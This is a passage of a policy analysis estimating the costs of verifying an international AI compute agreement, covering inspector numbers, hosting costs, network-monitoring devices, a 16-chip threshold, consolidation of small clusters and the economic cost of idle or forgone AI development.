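Suppose the ten largest sites have permanent posts of 30 inspectors each, the number Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for the American team at Votkinsk. Teams of six visit the other 290 sites four times a year and stay for five days. The number of inspectors is

I = 30P + (V × v × s × d) / w

where P is the number of permanent posts, V is the number of visited sites, v is the visits each receives per year, s is the size of a team, d is the length of a visit in days, and w is the number of days a year that one inspector can spend in the field. If w is 100, the visits take 34,800 field days and 348 travelling inspectors. The posts need another 300, for a total of 648.

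The base case assumes an inspector costs $250,000 a year, which covers a salary like those at the IAEA or OPCW plus benefits, training and equipment. Almost every other figure in the table is also an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 648 at $250,000 | 162 |
| Travel and lodging | 6,960 individual trips at $5,000; $50,000 a year for each inspector at a post | 50 |
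| Analysts | One for every two sites, at $250,000 | 38 |
| Satellite pictures | One of each site every month, at $3,000 | 11 |
| Cameras, seals and instruments | $100,000 per site | 30 |
| Headquarters | 36% of the items above | 104 |
| **Inspectorate's budget** | | **395** |
| Hosting visits | Ten staff for ten days per visit, at $1,000 a day | 116 |
| Hosting posts | 60 staff per post, at $200,000 | 120 |
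| **Total** | | **631** |

The headquarters share is based on that of the IAEA, which spends about 36 cents on computing, management and planning for every euro it spends on the rest of its verification work. The figure of 60 staff at each post comes from the 1990 forecast of how many Americans would escort and guard the Soviet monitors at Magna.

Two comparisons with real inspection systems suggest that the total is too low. The IAEA's whole verification budget is 2.5 times what it spends on its inspection divisions. Applying that ratio to the first two rows would raise the AI inspectorate's budget from $395 million to $530 million. Under START, hosting inspections cost the United States at least four times as much as sending inspectors to Russia. Applying that ratio would raise the hosts' costs from $236 million to about $850 million. Using both ratios would raise the total to about $1.4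 billion.

Hosting inspectors should be cheaper at a data centre than at a missile base. A data centre already has guards and escorts visitors, and because the inspectors would come every quarter, the host could use the same staff each time. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so one team at each company could prepare many sites.

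A permanent post would cost the inspectorate and the host together about $25 million a year. That estimate looks about right, since the United States paid the equivalent of $33 million in 2026 dollars to keep its own monitors at Votkinsk and host Soviet ones at Magna.

Starting the system would cost about $510 million extra. If one inspector can check the serial numbers of 1,000 chips a day, counting 20 million chips would take about 200 inspectors one year and cost $50 million. Paying all 648 inspectors for six months of training before their first visit would cost another $81 million. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for rerunning samples of declared work. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a ten-megawatt centre would cost about $380 million.

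### Changing one assumption at a time

In the table below, the cost of analysts, pictures and equipment rises with the number of sites. Headquarters costs rise with the amount of work but not with inspectors' pay.

| Change from the base case | Inspectors | Total bill, including hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 648 | $630 million |
| 150 sites | 468 | $430 million |
| 500 sites | 888 | $900 million |
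| 2,000 sites | 2,688 | $2.9 billion |
| One inspector in five costs $1.5 million | 648 | $790 million |
| Every inspector costs $1.5 million | 648 | $1.4 billion |
| Visits every month | 1,344 | $1.2 billion |
| No permanent posts | 360 | $400 million |
| 50 permanent posts | 1,800 | $1.6 billion |
| Permanent posts at all 300 sites | 9,000 | $7.4 billion |

With 150 sites, the 468 inspectors alone would cost $117 million a year at the base rate, or $702 million if all were paid like frontier AI engineers. Paying engineers' rates only to the fifth of the staff who read code and judge safety tests would raise the base bill by about a quarter.

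Permanent posts affect the bill more than staff pay does. Replacing four visits a year with a permanent post raises the cost of checking a site from $1.3 million to $25 million. The ten posts in the base case account for 39% of the bill but cover perhaps a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity.

If each of a post's 30 staff works 220 days a year, about 18 are on duty on a given day, or six per eight-hour shift. Keeping 30 people at the site every day would take about 50 staff per post and raise the total cost to $700 million.

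A strict agreement might nevertheless need inspectors at every site in its first years. The online notes to the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argue that until remote monitoring is more secure, either inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or the owners would have to switch the chips off. A smaller post, with one inspector on duty around the clock, could work at most sites. Each post would take about five staff, so 300 sites would need 1,500 inspectors, at a cost of $375 million a year in pay.

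### Verification hardware

Devices that record a data centre's network traffic could replace some inspectors, but nobody has mass-produced them, so any price is a guess. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to be cheap by comparison.

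The number of devices depends on where engineers put them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. At eight chips per server, that is about 2.5 million servers.

| Placement | Devices | Assumed price each | Total | Per year over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every server, low price | 2.5 million | $1,000 | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
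| Every server, high price | 2.5 million | $10,000 | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Every rack of 72 chips | 280,000 | $10,000 | $2.8 billion | $560 million |
| The data centre's outside connections, one per 4,000 chips | 5,000 | $100,000 | $500 million | $100 million |

Even the expensive devices would add little to the price of a new data centre. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the price of a modern Nvidia rack with 72 chips at about $3 million, so a $10,000 device would add 0.3%. (The paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), estimates that the rack makes up two-thirds of the cost of building the data centre around it.)

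Devices on the outside connections are by far the cheapest option, but they monitor only what enters and leaves. Cankaya and colleagues explain that the devices would make it hard for an operator to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but would not directly stop the run. Each data centre would also need physical monitoring to ensure that all its traffic went through the devices.

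The cost of fitting devices to servers grows with the number of chips, while a post costs roughly the same at any site. Suppose the devices let the inspectorate replace a post with four visits a year, saving $23 million a year. Over five years, that would justify spending up to about $9,300 per server at a site with 100,000 chips, but only $930 at a site with a million. Posts may therefore remain the better value at the very largest sites, while devices would save more at medium-sized ones.

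### What a 16-chip limit would do

A lower compute threshold forces inspectors to check smaller clusters of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one of the strictest limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow no more than 16 *H100-equivalents* outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed the limit.

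The limit of 16 H100s is based partly on training times. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach the banned level. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would mostly not affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues also admit that they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

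No one has counted the small clusters. As a rough guide, suppose that 300 sites have at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and that the number of sites rises tenfold each time the minimum size falls a hundredfold. The number with at least x H100-equivalents is then

N(x) = 300 × √(10,000 / x)

This rule is only an illustration, but if the largest site has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the rule implies a world total of about 37 million, which is close to the estimate from the power figures.

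| Smallest cluster checked (H100-equivalents) | Run it could complete in 290 days | Sites | Bill with four visits a year and ten posts | Pay for one inspector always on duty at each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ operations | 300 | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 950 | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 100 | 10²⁴ | 3,000 | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 7,500 | $10.2 billion | $9.4 billion |

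Each tenfold cut in the threshold roughly triples the number of sites and more than doubles the cost. The estimates for quarterly visits in the lower rows are too high, because two inspectors could check a 20-chip cluster in a day. Continuous monitoring doesn't get cheaper at smaller sites in the same way, because an inspector has to be present however few chips there are.

That is a strong reason to *consolidate* chips, or move them from many small sites into fewer, larger ones. The draft would let big data centres stay where they are but would move clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared, monitored facilities. Their owners could keep the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. If 20 new facilities replaced all the small clusters in the table, the number of sites would fall from 7,500 to 970. The annual cost in pay of keeping one inspector on duty at each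 would fall from $9.4 billion to $1.2 billion.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that consolidation also lets an operator cut the power to every chip in a facility from one place, so a shutdown would still work if other checks failed. Scher and colleagues add that other states could monitor a few large sites, and disable them if necessary, more easily than thousands of small ones. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough to rely on remote monitoring instead.

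Moving the chips would be expensive, though. By the same rule, the small clusters hold about 830,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the cost of the buildings, land and utility works for a gigawatt at $12 billion. Existing data centres might have room for some of the chips, but governments would probably also have to compensate the owners.

Scher and colleagues argue that this is worth doing even for about 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, because the risk depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Working together, 830,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four days. But it would be difficult to combine thousands of scattered clusters without being noticed, so the case for the limit is stronger if a much smaller run would already be dangerous.

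Finding the clusters may be harder than paying people to visit them. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think the search for hidden sites would fail first, while states could keep control of monitored sites and new chips even at low thresholds. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about ten megawatts, or around 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones.

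Sales records would help, but 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count are not assigned to a specific company. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of these to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

The draft gives two timetables for the search. Its main text would give states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. An appendix sets out a slower and more plausible timetable. Sites with over 10,000 H100-equivalents would be registered on the first day, those with over 1,000 by the tenth day and those with over 100 by the hundredth, but the rest could take two years.

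The cost of checking would also rise as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five after one year to offer the same protection, and the number of sites in the illustration would rise from 7,500 to 13,000. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. That might slow the rise in cost, but it would require more monitoring.

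### How the bill compares

The inspectorate's $395 million would be roughly twice the IAEA's regular verification budget of €171.4 million, or about one and a half times the €223.7 million the agency says it needs. The IAEA figures exclude hosts' costs, so they are not comparable with the AI total of $630 million. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 sites, over four times as many as the AI inspectorate would. The AI inspectorate would spend about $1.3 million per site against the IAEA's $145,000, mainly because each data centre visited would receive 120 inspector-days a year, while an average nuclear site receives about 11.

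The cost would be tiny compared with the industry's spending. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $630 million would be about 0.06% of it, or $31 for each of the 20.2 million chips. Even the $10 billion for visiting every cluster of 16 or more chips would be only about 1% of capital spending. Raising the money from governments could still be hard. Scher and colleagues would charge the whole regular budget to the members of the agreement's executive council, which at first would be only the United States and China. Each would owe about $200 million a year in the base case, over ten times the American share of the OPCW's budget.

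### Idle chips

Checking can also stop data centres from doing useful work. If servers last five years and buildings last 20, a gigawatt of capacity at Epoch AI's construction costs comes to about $5.8 billion a year for its owners, before electricity. For the world's estimated 34 gigawatts, that is about $200 billion a year, or $540 million a day.

Stopping every AI data centre for just over one day a year would therefore cost about as much as checking the agreement. If logging, network limits and inspections together reduced useful capacity by 1%, the loss would be $2 billion a year, three times the cost of checking. A government choosing between two methods should care more about how much each slows the chips than about how many inspectors each needs.

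Some of the interruptions might cost little, because inspectors could do some of their work when equipment is idle or under maintenance. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average because of such periods. However, a short-notice visit loses much of its value if the host can choose the time.

The loss would be far larger if verification failed. Under the draft, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check. Switching off half the world's capacity for a year would cost owners about $100 billion, less what they saved on electricity. Customers could lose more than that if they had no good substitute, but construction costs don't measure that loss.

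### Costs without a usable price

The most important cost missing from this budget is the search for secret sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. If each site held 1,000 of them, there would be between 100 and 1,000 sites to find. The search would fall mostly to intelligence agencies, which don't publish what they spend on such work. Visiting a site would cost little compared with finding it.

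Leaked secrets are equally hard to price. A training method stolen by an inspector could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, or almost nothing if the rival was about to discover it anyway. Some military data centres add to the problem because they have more than 16 H100-equivalents but do no AI work. The notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest less intrusive checks at such sites, but accept that other members might consider this unfair.

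The largest unknown is the value of the AI development that an agreement would prevent. This is separate from the cost of idle chips, since a state could ban large training runs and use the same chips to run existing models. An agreement that only required safety tests might delay new models by a few weeks, whereas the draft from Scher and colleagues could halt progress towards more capable general models for decades. They acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

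Spending on AI is a poor measure of that loss. Data centres, hardware and networking accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but if companies stopped building them, some of the workers and money would go to other projects. The loss depends on how much faster the economy would have grown, and on how many diseases better AI would have helped to treat and scientific problems it would have helped to solve. If an agreement cut American growth by just 0.1 percentage points, an economy of about $30 trillion would be $30 billion smaller after a year, nearly 50 times the cost of checking. The harm that an agreement might prevent is just as uncertain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and anyone who accepts that estimate will probably consider a $30 billion annual loss worth bearing. Someone who considers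 the danger remote could support the inspections but oppose the limits.
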